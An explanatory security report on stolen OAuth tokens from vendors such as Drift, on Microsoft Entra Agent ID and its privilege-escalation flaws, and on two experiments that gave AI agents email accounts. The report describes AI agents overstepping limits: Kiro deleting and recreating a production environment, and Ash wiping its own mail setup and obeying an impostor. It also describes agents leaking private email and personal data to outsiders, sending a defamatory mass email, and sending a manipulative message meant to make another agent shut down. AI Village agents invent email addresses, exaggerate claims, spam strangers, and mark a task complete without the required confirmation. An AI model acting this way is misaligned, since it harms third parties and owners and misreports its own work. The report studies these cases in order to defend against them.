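**Address restrictions** have the best evidence behind them, because Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, had them in place. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because the request came from outside the address range Okta allowed. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described "a short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop.

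The evidence that restricting addresses protected Okta comes from Okta's own logs, and the company has an interest in the story because it sells access controls. But its account fits what others published. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 attacker addresses Google lists, 18 are exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and two belong to hosting providers. The restriction was a Salesforce setting that other customers could have used. Okta says it lost nothing, while Cloudflare, which also faced attackers with a valid Drift token, says they took its support cases.

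Okta admits the restrictions took significant effort. It had to route its employees through a private network with fixed addresses, and it says many online services don't offer them. CyberScoop describes the work for API calls as manual and often laborious, because each vendor has to supply its addresses. Restricting a single vendor's agent should be easier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says Drift had made its address ranges available before the theft, so a customer could have copied them into Salesforce.

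An address restriction would therefore have prevented the theft as the attackers carried it out, but they had already entered Drift's environment and might have been able to send the same requests from there. The restriction also protects only the system where an administrator sets it. The software company Elastic reports that its Salesforce system was untouched but that the theft exposed one of its email accounts through a separate integration called Drift Email.

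A **sender-constrained token** is bound to a client's key. One way to bind it is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth. The vendor's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The software signs a short statement with the private key for every request, and the receiving service rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong. Mutual TLS does something similar with a certificate that the software presents when it opens the connection.

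Binding tokens to a private key could have prevented the Drift theft if Salesloft had protected the key better than the tokens. Okta argues that binding stops an attacker from using a vendor's stolen tokens on another machine, but this is too optimistic for a case like Drift's. An intruder who could read tokens in the AWS environment might also have been able to read a private key stored beside them. To prevent that, the vendor would need to keep the key in hardware or in a service that signs requests without releasing it. Even then, someone who controlled the vendor's software could use it to get requests signed. A customer cannot set up binding alone, because the vendor and the receiving service both have to support it.

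**Shorter lifetimes** would have helped less. Making an access token expire after an hour does little to stop a thief who can renew it. Renewal normally requires the application's own secret as well as a refresh token, and neither Google nor Salesloft says whether the attackers had Drift's secret. If they didn't, short-lived access tokens could have ended the ten-day campaign much sooner. Google's team recommends setting session timeouts in Salesforce for this reason. But the attackers took Cloudflare's case text within minutes, so even a one-hour limit might not have prevented that theft. Making the refresh tokens expire daily would have protected more, but an administrator would have had to approve Drift again every day.

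**Narrower scopes** would have limited the loss but not prevented the theft. Cloudflare's exposure was limited to its support cases, and a sales chat agent may have little need to read old ones. Microsoft notes that the attackers inherited the privileges of both the user and the application, so a company should check the Salesforce account an agent connects through as well as the scopes on its token. The narrow access granted to Drift Email did limit the loss. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers used Drift Email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, but could not have read any mailbox that a customer had not specifically connected.

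Companies can also remove the credentials a thief would look for. Google's team recommends that victims search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys and revoke any they find. A company could run the same search before connecting an agent.

### Emergency revocation

Revoking the tokens stopped further use of them but did not recover the stolen data. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last theft for which Google gave a date. According to Salesforce Ben, Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. By 25 August it had disabled its Drift account, removed Salesloft's software and replaced credentials for connected services.

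The first revocation did not cover all the stolen tokens. Salesloft had told customers without a Salesforce connection that the incident did not affect them, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used the Drift Email tokens. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration, more than a week after the Salesforce tokens had stopped working. Google's team then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

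Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. For customers connected through OAuth, it changed the keys that identified its software to other services, which invalidated all the affected tokens. A vendor that holds every customer's tokens can cut them off quickly, although an intruder can also steal them all at once. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke the key themselves in each connected service.

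The emergency measures also interrupted work that was apparently safe. On 28 August, Salesforce disconnected Drift and, later that day, all of Salesloft's other products, although Salesloft said it had found no malicious activity in their integrations. Salesforce reconnected the other products on 7 September but left Drift disconnected. For those ten days, Salesloft's users could not import records from Salesforce or log their activity there. An organization whose agents depend on one vendor should plan how people will do the work during such an interruption.

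Customers shouldn't have to wait for the vendor to act. Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, now lets an administrator cancel an organization's OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting its support staff. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* explains that the cancellation also covers connections made through remote MCP servers, but leaves personal API tokens, agent tokens and browser sessions working. An administrator who uses this feature in an emergency still needs a list of those other credentials.

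### Later thefts of the same kind

Attackers did the same thing to Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, from late October 2025. Okta says that tokens belonging to more than 200 organizations were exposed. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and says the same controls protected it again. BeyondMachines attributes the Gainsight breach to data stolen earlier from Drift, but neither Okta nor Microsoft makes that connection.

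In June 2026 attackers stole customers' OAuth tokens from Klue, a service that gives sales teams information about competitors. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), citing the security company Huntress, says the attackers got in with an old, unused test credential that still worked, then added code to Klue's systems to collect the tokens. When Klue alerted its customers on 13 June, two days after the break-in, the attackers were already querying those customers' systems, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026). The affected customers included Huntress and Tanium, a security company that had also reported unauthorized access through Drift the year before.

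Salesforce has mostly responded by disconnecting the affected vendor. It revoked Gainsight's tokens in November 2025 and disabled Klue's connection on 17 June 2026, the same day it marked its Drift advisory as resolved. The advisories on Drift and Klue contain no new requirements for how vendors store tokens. Salesforce also worked with Microsoft on more detailed monitoring, so customers who use both companies' security products can see which connected application made a request and what scopes it has. The same update to Microsoft's product identifies applications idle for 90 days or more. Both features help customers find problems, but customers still have to restrict the applications themselves.

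An attack in October 2026 needed only one credential. ConnectWise sells a backup service that customers authorize to read and write their Microsoft 365 data, and the service's application credential worked in every organization that had granted access. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress confirmed break-ins at 162 or more organizations. The sign-ins came from a hosting provider, not the Microsoft infrastructure the application normally used, so restricting the credential to known IP addresses might have blocked this attack too.

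Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group whose AI agents attempted 2,900 sign-ins a minute. No administrator could revoke access that quickly, so any restriction on the credential would have had to be in place beforehand. In one customer's account, a ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and, within about five minutes, added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications. ConnectWise later disabled its own connections, but ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that the company warned customers this "does not reverse changes previously made" in their accounts. Each customer therefore had to check its other applications for credentials the attackers had left behind.

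## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and accounts made for agents

An organization that runs its own agents can keep their credentials away from a vendor, but it must still decide whose permissions the agents will use. The simplest choice is to let an agent inherit the permissions of the employee who starts it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) apparently used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, this way when one of the company's services went down in December 2025.

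The Financial Times reported the story in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it.

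Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, AWS's spending analysis tool, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* points out that AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident, which fits poorly with blaming one user. Employees also described a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

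The press account relies on unnamed employees, and Amazon's review is internal, so outsiders cannot check why Kiro deleted anything. The disagreement matters less for provisioning, because in both versions Kiro could do the damage only because the engineer's role allowed it. If Kiro had had its own identity, AWS could have given it fewer permissions than the engineer without restricting the engineer.

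### Blueprints, agent identities and agents' user accounts

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a product for creating such identities. It extends Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, in which each organization has its own directory, called a tenant. Administrators work with three main kinds of entry:

- A **blueprint** is the template from which an organization makes agents of one kind. It holds their common settings and their credentials. Each tenant that uses the blueprint also has a local entry for it, the blueprint principal, which creates the agents.
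- An **agent identity** belongs to one agent, which uses it to get access to other systems. It is a type of service principal, Entra's term for the entry that represents a piece of software in a tenant. It has its own permissions but no credential of its own.
- An **agent's user account** is optional. It lets the agent have things that Microsoft's services provide only to users, such as a mailbox, a calendar, file storage in OneDrive and a presence in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service.

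Microsoft advises creating the user account only for an agent that must act as a user. Each agent identity can have at most one such account, which can't be reassigned to a different agent.

Microsoft publishes instructions for giving Entra identities to agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a company can keep one directory for agents on different clouds. A related product, Agent 365, uses those identities and gives administrators one place to find and manage all their agents.

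### An invoice agent from creation to retirement

Suppose the company with the invoice agent moves it to Entra. An administrator creates a blueprint, and the same step creates the blueprint principal and a first agent identity, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Entra requires a sponsor for the blueprint and for the agent. The company chooses the head of accounts, who knows whether the agent is still useful. It can also appoint an owner, usually a developer, to manage the settings and credentials, but Entra doesn't require one. Microsoft lets guests from outside the organization be owners or sponsors.

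A company that wants somebody to review new agents should also check the "Users can create agent blueprints" setting. When the setting is on, any user in the tenant can create a blueprint, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation with AI-generated summaries.

The administrator then gives the agent permission to read the invoice folder. The agent's other three permissions are in the finance system, where the new identity is useful only if the system accepts Entra's tokens. If the finance system accepts only API keys, the agent needs a key that Entra does not control.

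Suppliers send their invoices by email, so this agent also needs a user account. The blueprint cannot create one until an administrator gives it that permission. Datadog's researchers reported in June 2026 that the account could not be created in the admin centre, the website where administrators manage Entra, but only through a request to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft 365. The account cannot have a password, so an attacker has none to guess or steal.

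The mailbox appears only after the administrator assigns the account a suitable Microsoft 365 licence. The mailbox usually takes 10 to 15 minutes to appear but can take up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which dates from the product's preview. Colleagues can then find the agent in the organization chart and mention it in Teams. The administrator can also add the account to groups, which can easily give it too much access. If the accounts department has a group that can open payroll files, adding the agent to the group lets it open them too.

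The agent has no credential of its own, so signing in takes several exchanges:

1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a token that is good only for the next exchange.
2. The software presents that token and receives an access token for one system, such as the document store.
3. To read the mailbox, the software makes a further exchange, in which it uses a token issued to the agent identity to obtain one for the user account.

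No person has to be present for any of this. However, agents cannot use Entra's sign-in pages, so Microsoft says they cannot use single sign-on to enter web applications. They have to use APIs instead.

**A change of sponsor.** Two years later the head of accounts leaves. Entra can automatically transfer the sponsorship to her manager, a feature that Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists as generally available. Administrators can set up Microsoft's workflows to email the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Without these workflows, the transfer happens without notification, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. The new sponsor may then not know that the agent exists.

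If the new sponsor sees the agent doing something odd, he can disable it, but only an owner or an administrator can re-enable or restore it. Microsoft's documentation used to state that sponsors could re-enable agents, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in the same change log, records a correction in September 2026. This division seems sensible because it lets a sponsor with no technical knowledge stop an agent quickly, though an agent without an owner then has to wait for an administrator to re-enable it.

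Microsoft is also previewing policies that periodically prompt sponsors to reconfirm their agents. Another preview policy, described in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Like the expiry of idle refresh tokens, the inactivity policy catches a forgotten agent only if the agent has stopped running, and it could disable one that runs only once a quarter.

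**Deletion.** When the company replaces the invoice agent, it can first disable the identity, which stops the agent from signing in without deleting anything. If it then deletes the identity, an administrator has 30 days to restore it. If it deletes the blueprint, Entra also deletes every agent made from it, though Microsoft says this cleanup may start hours or days later. An administrator who restores the blueprint after the cleanup has to restore each agent separately.

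Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the user account. The deletion guide says the cleanup removes it along with the agent identity, but Microsoft's FAQ says the account stays in the tenant until an administrator removes it, unable to sign in but not marked as disabled or deleted. For a time, the deletion guide contained a note asking Microsoft's engineers to confirm which was true. The China-cloud edition of the guide now tells administrators to manually delete any user accounts that the cleanup misses. A company should therefore check for the account after the deletion.

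Some decisions remain regardless of the cleanup, and they are easier to make while the account is still active. An API key for the finance system keeps working because Entra did not issue it. Suppliers still have the agent's email address, so somebody has to receive their invoices, and colleagues may need documents from its OneDrive.

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, can also end the 30-day period early by permanently deleting an entry. A preview feature blocks this for the first seven days, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026). The feature covers the entries used by Agent ID, but administrators have to select which entries to protect and cannot remove the protection later. It does not prevent the first deletion, which stops the agent's work immediately.

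### Whose permissions apply, and which rules can stop the agent

The invoice agent could act on behalf of a clerk who has signed in to it, under its agent identity, or through its user account. The choice determines which conditional access rules apply. These sign-in rules allow or refuse access based on factors such as location, device and signs of risk.

| How the agent acts | Whose permissions apply | How its requests are logged | Which sign-in rules apply |
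|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a person | The person's, within what the agent has been delegated | As the person's, in the log of non-interactive user sign-ins | Rules for that person |
| Under its agent identity | The agent's own | As those of an application or service principal | Rules for that agent or its blueprint |
| Through its user account | The account's, including those from its groups | As those of a user | Rules for agents' user accounts |

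Microsoft says the most common pattern is delegated access, in which an agent acts on behalf of a person. It suits an agent that helps the clerk while she works. Entra's token identifies both the agent and the clerk, and the company can require her to supply a second factor before she authorizes the agent.

But Entra applies only the rules for the clerk while the agent is acting for her, and ignores any rules aimed at the agent. A company rule that blocks risky agents will therefore not stop this one. The company could disable the agent identity or block the clerk, which would also interrupt her other work.

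An agent working under its own identity is easier to single out. A rule can deny it access to the payroll system without affecting any employee. But no person can supply a second factor or otherwise resolve a warning, so blocking is the only option Microsoft offers for such an agent when it is risky. Microsoft also suggests that administrators block all agents except approved ones, after first running the rule in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked.

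The user account is the easiest to overlook. Despite its name, a rule for "all users" does not cover it, and neither do rules for the agent identity or its blueprint. An administrator who blocks the invoice agent from a sensitive folder may therefore find that the agent can still open the folder through its user account. The company needs a separate rule for these accounts. That rule can also require an approved device if the agent runs on a managed machine such as a cloud desktop.

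Conditional access can only protect systems that rely on Entra for sign-in. An agent that finds an API key in a file, as the Cursor agent did at PocketOS, can use the key without Entra receiving a request. Entra checks the rules when it issues or renews a token, so a new rule may not affect an agent until its current token expires. Some services can enforce rules sooner for certain events.

These controls also cost extra. A company needs a licence for Agent 365, or for the Microsoft 365 E7 package that includes it, to use conditional access for agents, according to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026). Without one, a company could give its agents separate identities but could not apply these sign-in rules to them.

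A separate identity gives an agent its own name in the log, but Microsoft says that its audit logs do not distinguish agents' entries from others by default. An agent identity looks like any other application, and an agent's user account looks like a person's. An investigator has to look up the entry or compare it with the sign-in logs to find out that it belongs to an agent. A clear naming convention for agents would save time.

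### Whether a separate identity reduces permissions

The security firm Compass Security (2026) tested which permissions Microsoft lets an administrator give an agent. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions, across 79 Microsoft and other services, to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed the other 944.

Most permissions are harmless in the right hands, and an agent that could receive none would be useless, so the 91% that Entra allowed does not measure danger. But Compass classified six of the allowed permissions as dangerous because they could help someone take control of the tenant. For example, Entra blocks the permission to create and change every application in the tenant, but allows a similar one that lets an agent add credentials to existing applications. Someone with that permission could then act as one of those applications.

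Entra also does not allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, the role with the widest powers in a tenant, but an agent can be an Exchange Administrator, who manages the organization's email. Compass found no restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so an agent could become the owner of important resources there.

Entra's limits therefore block only a few extreme grants. They would probably not have stopped an administrator from copying the shared account's 40 permissions to the invoice agent's new identity. The separate identity helps because it makes a narrow grant practical. When 12 programs share an account, nobody can remove a permission without checking all 12 programs. An agent's own identity needs only the permissions that agent uses.

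An administrator can approve a set of permissions once for a blueprint, and all the agents made from it inherit them. Both Compass and Datadog Security Labs found that these inherited permissions do not appear on the agent's own entry, so an administrator who sees one permission listed for the invoice agent may be missing several others. A full review has to cover the agent's direct permissions, those it inherits from the blueprint, and any that its roles and groups add.

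Compass recommends that agents act on behalf of a person where possible, instead of holding permissions of their own. An agent's own permission can cover every mailbox or file in the organization, while an agent acting for the clerk is limited to hers. The recommendation makes sense for an agent that helps one person. An agent that runs a nightly job with nobody present needs its own identity, and the administrator has to limit it to particular folders or mailboxes where the service allows this.

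### Who controls the blueprint

A stolen blueprint credential gives an attacker more access than any single agent's token. Since the agents have no credentials of their own, anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as all of them. Datadog's researchers put the limit at 250 agents per blueprint in each tenant, though Microsoft says the cap applies only to some outside platforms. If the invoice agent shares a blueprint with an agent that manages user accounts, whoever controls the blueprint has the permissions of both.

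The people with that control need not be administrators. Compass tested changes to a blueprint under different roles and found that the blueprint's owner could make all of them, including adding credentials. In a demonstration, an ordinary owner used the permissions of an agent made from the blueprint to become a Global Administrator. The only tested change sponsors could make was to add more sponsors. A company should choose owners for powerful agents as carefully as it chooses administrators.

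Keeping such agents on a separate blueprint would also limit the damage. However, a sign-in rule for one blueprint automatically covers every agent identity made from it, including later ones, so using more blueprints means managing more rules. A small number of blueprints, each for agents with similar permissions, looks like a reasonable compromise.

A blueprint that belongs to a vendor creates the same problem as Drift. The vendor holds the credential in its own tenant and can use it to act as the agents in each customer's tenant, as can an intruder who gains control of the blueprint. Compass also found that a blueprint can always create more agents in a tenant that has accepted it, even when the list of approved permissions does not show this. The new agents inherit whatever the customer approved. A customer that reviews only the agents it knows about could therefore miss one that an intruder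 added.

### The flaw in the Agent ID Administrator role

Microsoft also created a role for managing agent identities, the Agent ID Administrator, and documented it as limited to agents. In February 2026 the security company Silverfort discovered that someone with the role could become the owner of almost any application's service principal in the tenant, including those unrelated to agents, then add a credential and sign in as that application. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* shows a test user taking over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role.

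Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because Microsoft built agent identities on top of service principals. The role could change the owners of agents, and Entra apparently failed to check whether the service principal being changed belonged to an agent. The mistake was more dangerous because the admin centre did not mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did. A company could have given the role to a junior employee, thinking it only allowed him to manage agents.

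Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft confirmed on 9 April that a fix had reached all its clouds. The same attempt now produces a "Forbidden" error, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fix restored the intended limit, but Compass's later tests show that an Agent ID Administrator can still take over any blueprint and its agents, as the role is meant to allow. Few of Silverfort's customers had assigned the role before the fix, so the exposure was probably small.

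### How widely organizations use agent identities

Silverfort also examined its customers' tenants. Slightly more than half had agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. Silverfort does not give the number of customers, and companies that buy identity security software may not be typical. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that look less favourable, with nearly half of organizations running agents on shared keys. Both can be true, because a company can have a hundred agents in Entra and still run others on a shared key.

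A company can also acquire agent identities without deciding to. Microsoft uses them in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and in September 2026 it began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. In November, Microsoft announced that Agent 365 had passed 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). The count is Microsoft's own and does not show how many of the agents still do useful work or have a sponsor who knows about them. In a tenant with several hundred agents, a manager could inherit dozens at once when a colleague leaves.

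## Two experiments with agents that had their own email

An Entra user account can give an agent a mailbox within a day. The outcome depends on who writes to the agent and what it can do with their messages. Two projects have given agents their own email accounts and published the results. One was a two-week security exercise, run mostly by researchers at Northeastern University in the US. The other is AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage since April 2025.

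A dedicated mailbox gives the invoice agent the stable address its suppliers need and holds only the agent's correspondence. If the agent worked in a clerk's mailbox instead, it could read her payslips and everything else she has kept there. The agent can use sign-in codes and password-reset links sent to its own mailbox to recover access without a person's help, but an outsider could persuade it to pass them on. Strangers can also write to the address, which makes it a route for prompt injection.

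### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

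Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine at a cloud provider, with 20 GB of persistent storage. The virtual machines kept the agents off the researchers' personal computers, where OpenClaw would have had access to every local file and credential by default. Inside its machine, an agent could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions.

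The agents had ProtonMail accounts and used Discord, a chat service, to talk to people and to each other. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its machine. The owners had to help a lot with the email accounts, although one agent set up an email service by itself over several hours. At the start, the owners told the agents to send greetings to members of the lab, but gave them only the members' names. Some agents couldn't find the right address until a person corrected them.

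By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, such as an unanswered email. It can also run jobs at set times. Both features often failed during the experiment, and when they did, a person would tell the agent to check its mail. The agents answered routine messages themselves and raised suspicious ones with their owners on Discord. Because people started most of what the agents did, the experiment is a weaker test of unattended work than its setup suggests.

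The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one successful attack was enough to establish one. They did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed or document every failure. With six agents and such permissive settings, the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

### Outsiders who asked for the mail

One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, obtained a list of 124 emails from it. He complained about missing messages, rejected each solution Ash offered, and accused it of breaching privacy, for which it apologized. He then asked for a table of every message since the previous day, saying that time was running out and that a list would be faster to filter. Ash sent him the senders, subjects and message numbers, though most of the messages were unrelated to him. When he asked for the text as well, it sent him the contents of nine emails that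 had nothing to do with him.

Jarvis managed the email of an invented owner, Danny, whose messages contained a made-up Social Security number, bank account and medical details. It refused to give an outsider the Social Security number when he asked for it directly. But when he presented himself as a colleague with a deadline and asked for the emails, Jarvis gave him them with the number and bank account included. It returned six emails at first, then 18 conversations when he asked it to check for any it had missed.

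Neither agent mistook the researcher for its owner, but both lacked a rule about what anyone else could see, so verifying who was asking would not have been enough. An ordinary narrower scope would not have helped Ash much either, because permission to read the mailbox covers all of it. A purpose-built tool could have helped by returning only the messages exchanged with the person asking, though it would have needed that person's verified identity. For Jarvis, a separate mailbox with none of Danny's personal correspondence would have been simpler.

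Better judgement would have prevented both leaks. Jarvis refused the direct request for the number but was less careful with an email that contained it. Software that removes bank and identity numbers from outgoing text would have caught the number however the outsider phrased his request. Both conversations took place on Discord, so a filter on the agent's email alone would have missed the leaks.

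Doug and Mira also carried out most of the shell commands that an outsider requested, including listing folders and creating and transferring files. A narrower permission was the obvious safeguard here, since someone who only corresponds with an agent does not need its command line. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Andy, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but disclosed Andy's private email address in the process.

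### The impostor on Discord

Discord users can change the name that others see, but each account has a permanent ID. One researcher changed his display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In a channel where he and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as Chris. On his instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. It also changed its name and gave him administrative access.

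Ash could see the sender's ID in both channels, but in the new one it had nothing to compare it with, so it could not verify who was writing. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but these agents could edit their own instructions, so a later attacker might persuade one to replace the ID. It would be safer for the software that delivers messages to check the sender's ID before the model reads them, and to store the owner's ID where the agent cannot change it. Narrower permissions would also have limited the damage, because Ash did not need to be able to delete its configuration or appoint a new administrator.

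Email has the same weakness, since the sender chooses the name that appears beside the address. Mail services can check whether a message came from a server authorized to send for the domain in that address. The check catches crude forgeries, but it doesn't show who wrote the message, and mail from a stolen account passes it.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Chris again, told Ash that a named man was a violent threat, and instructed it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed the false accusation to everyone on its contact list and to others, and within minutes recipients were asking about it. Ash also tried to publish the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but Moltbook had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Checking the owner's identity would have stopped this. Better judgement might have too, since even a genuine owner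 should not be able to make an agent defame someone to its whole address book.

Checking the sender does not help if the agent follows instructions in a document that somebody else can edit. Another researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. He controlled the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash obeyed, and on one holiday it sent Flux a manipulative email intended to make Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because they were on a list of banned members, and gave another agent the link without being asked. An organization could have prevented this by letting only the owner change the files and links the agent gets its rules from.

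### The agent that disabled its mail client

In another case, a researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. Ash agreed, within limits, and said it would reply only by email. It then posted its reply on a public Discord channel, which revealed that there was a secret, though not the password. The researcher asked Ash to delete her email.

Ash had no tool for deleting a message, so it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then erased the mail setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email in the ProtonMail account, which the reset hadn't touched, and he had to reinstall the mail software. Shapira and colleagues at one point describe this as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server,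 but the mail survived.

Ash did ask for confirmation before a destructive step, but it asked someone it knew was not its owner. Proof of her identity would have changed nothing without a rule that only the owner can approve such a step. Removing Ash's permission to change its own mail settings would also have prevented the loss. A slightly wider permission might have too, because if Ash had been able to move one message to a recoverable trash folder, it might not have looked for anything more drastic. The agents in the Cornell study of harmless errors also often reacted to a missing file or permission by looking for a way around it.

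### Attacks that failed

The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to spread a fake system announcement that contained encoded instructions. It also did not follow instructions in an image or text made to look like a configuration command. Another researcher asked an agent to send her an email that appeared to come from her own address. The agent refused to forge the sender, even after she explained that this was a harmless exercise.

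Jarvis, which had already disclosed Danny's bank details, refused to change the account number in the stored emails. The outsider correctly pointed out that the agent shared storage with the mail software and could edit the files directly. Jarvis replied that it would only use the mail program's proper interface. Its judgement was good in this instance, but nothing else prevented the edit, which separate storage would have made impossible.

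In a more revealing attempt, a researcher posing as Andy, the agents' owner, emailed Doug and Mira. He wrote that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts, and asked them to ignore the "fake Andy" until he recovered them. Both agents suspected a trick and refused. They then asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation, received it, and considered the matter settled. Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, because a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, including a photograph, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have proved his identity to them and regained control.

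A researcher also asked Doug and Mira each to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When Andy later reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug warned that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them, and Mira agreed to stop. The warning was useful, but the two agents had the same model and owner and had still responded differently, so an organization cannot assume that an agent will refuse a request because a similar agent did.

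A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety in a study like this. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel.

### AI Village and the Christmas emails

The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* tried to cause trouble. Nobody tried to in AI Village, where the agents' worst known email problem came from pursuing their assigned goal.

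Sage gives each agent a Linux computer with internet access, a group chat and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. The agents keep their accounts and notes when Sage changes their goal, usually every week. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, says the agents need email to attempt real tasks such as running a shop or organizing an event.

At first the agents were too clumsy to bother many people. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o1 failed to send most of the emails it wrote, according to AI Digest, the site where Sage publishes its findings. By the autumn the agents had improved. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to email charities and games journalists about 300 times. Only a few dozen messages reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

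Most of the 300 emails contained errors or false claims. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a benefits eligibility tool the agents had built. One agent described this refusal to the others as "social proof", and the agents exaggerated the claim in successive emails until they were saying that Heifer used the tool around the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in the same period, all accurate. An organization that lets an agent write to outsiders therefore risks making false statements in its own name, even if it would have chosen every recipient itself.

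On 22 December 2025, Sage asked the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you notes. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11, and that the agents counted 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day. A language model wrote this account, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes. The account includes only one warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

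One recipient was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the message from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found a change that Pike had made to Go's code on GitHub and added ".patch" to its web address, which revealed his email address. It then spent several sessions typing six paragraphs of thanks into Gmail. After checking that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, it recorded the act as complete, although Sage had asked for proof that the recipient was pleased and the agent had confirmed only that it had sent the email.

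Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The software developer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not kindness and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter.

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's code, and within 40 minutes he had to also forbid unsolicited contributions and comments on GitHub. He conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents were writing to charities. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith also defended the project, telling critics that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

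Willison objects that Sage let agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the messages, and considers the agents' factual mistakes secondary. That seems right. Verifying who gave the instructions would have made no difference, since they came from the agents' real operator. Better judgement would have helped, but the goal rewarded volume and the agents misjudged what strangers would welcome. A permission setting that blocked messages to new recipients would have been enough to prevent the problem.

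### AI Village's present rules

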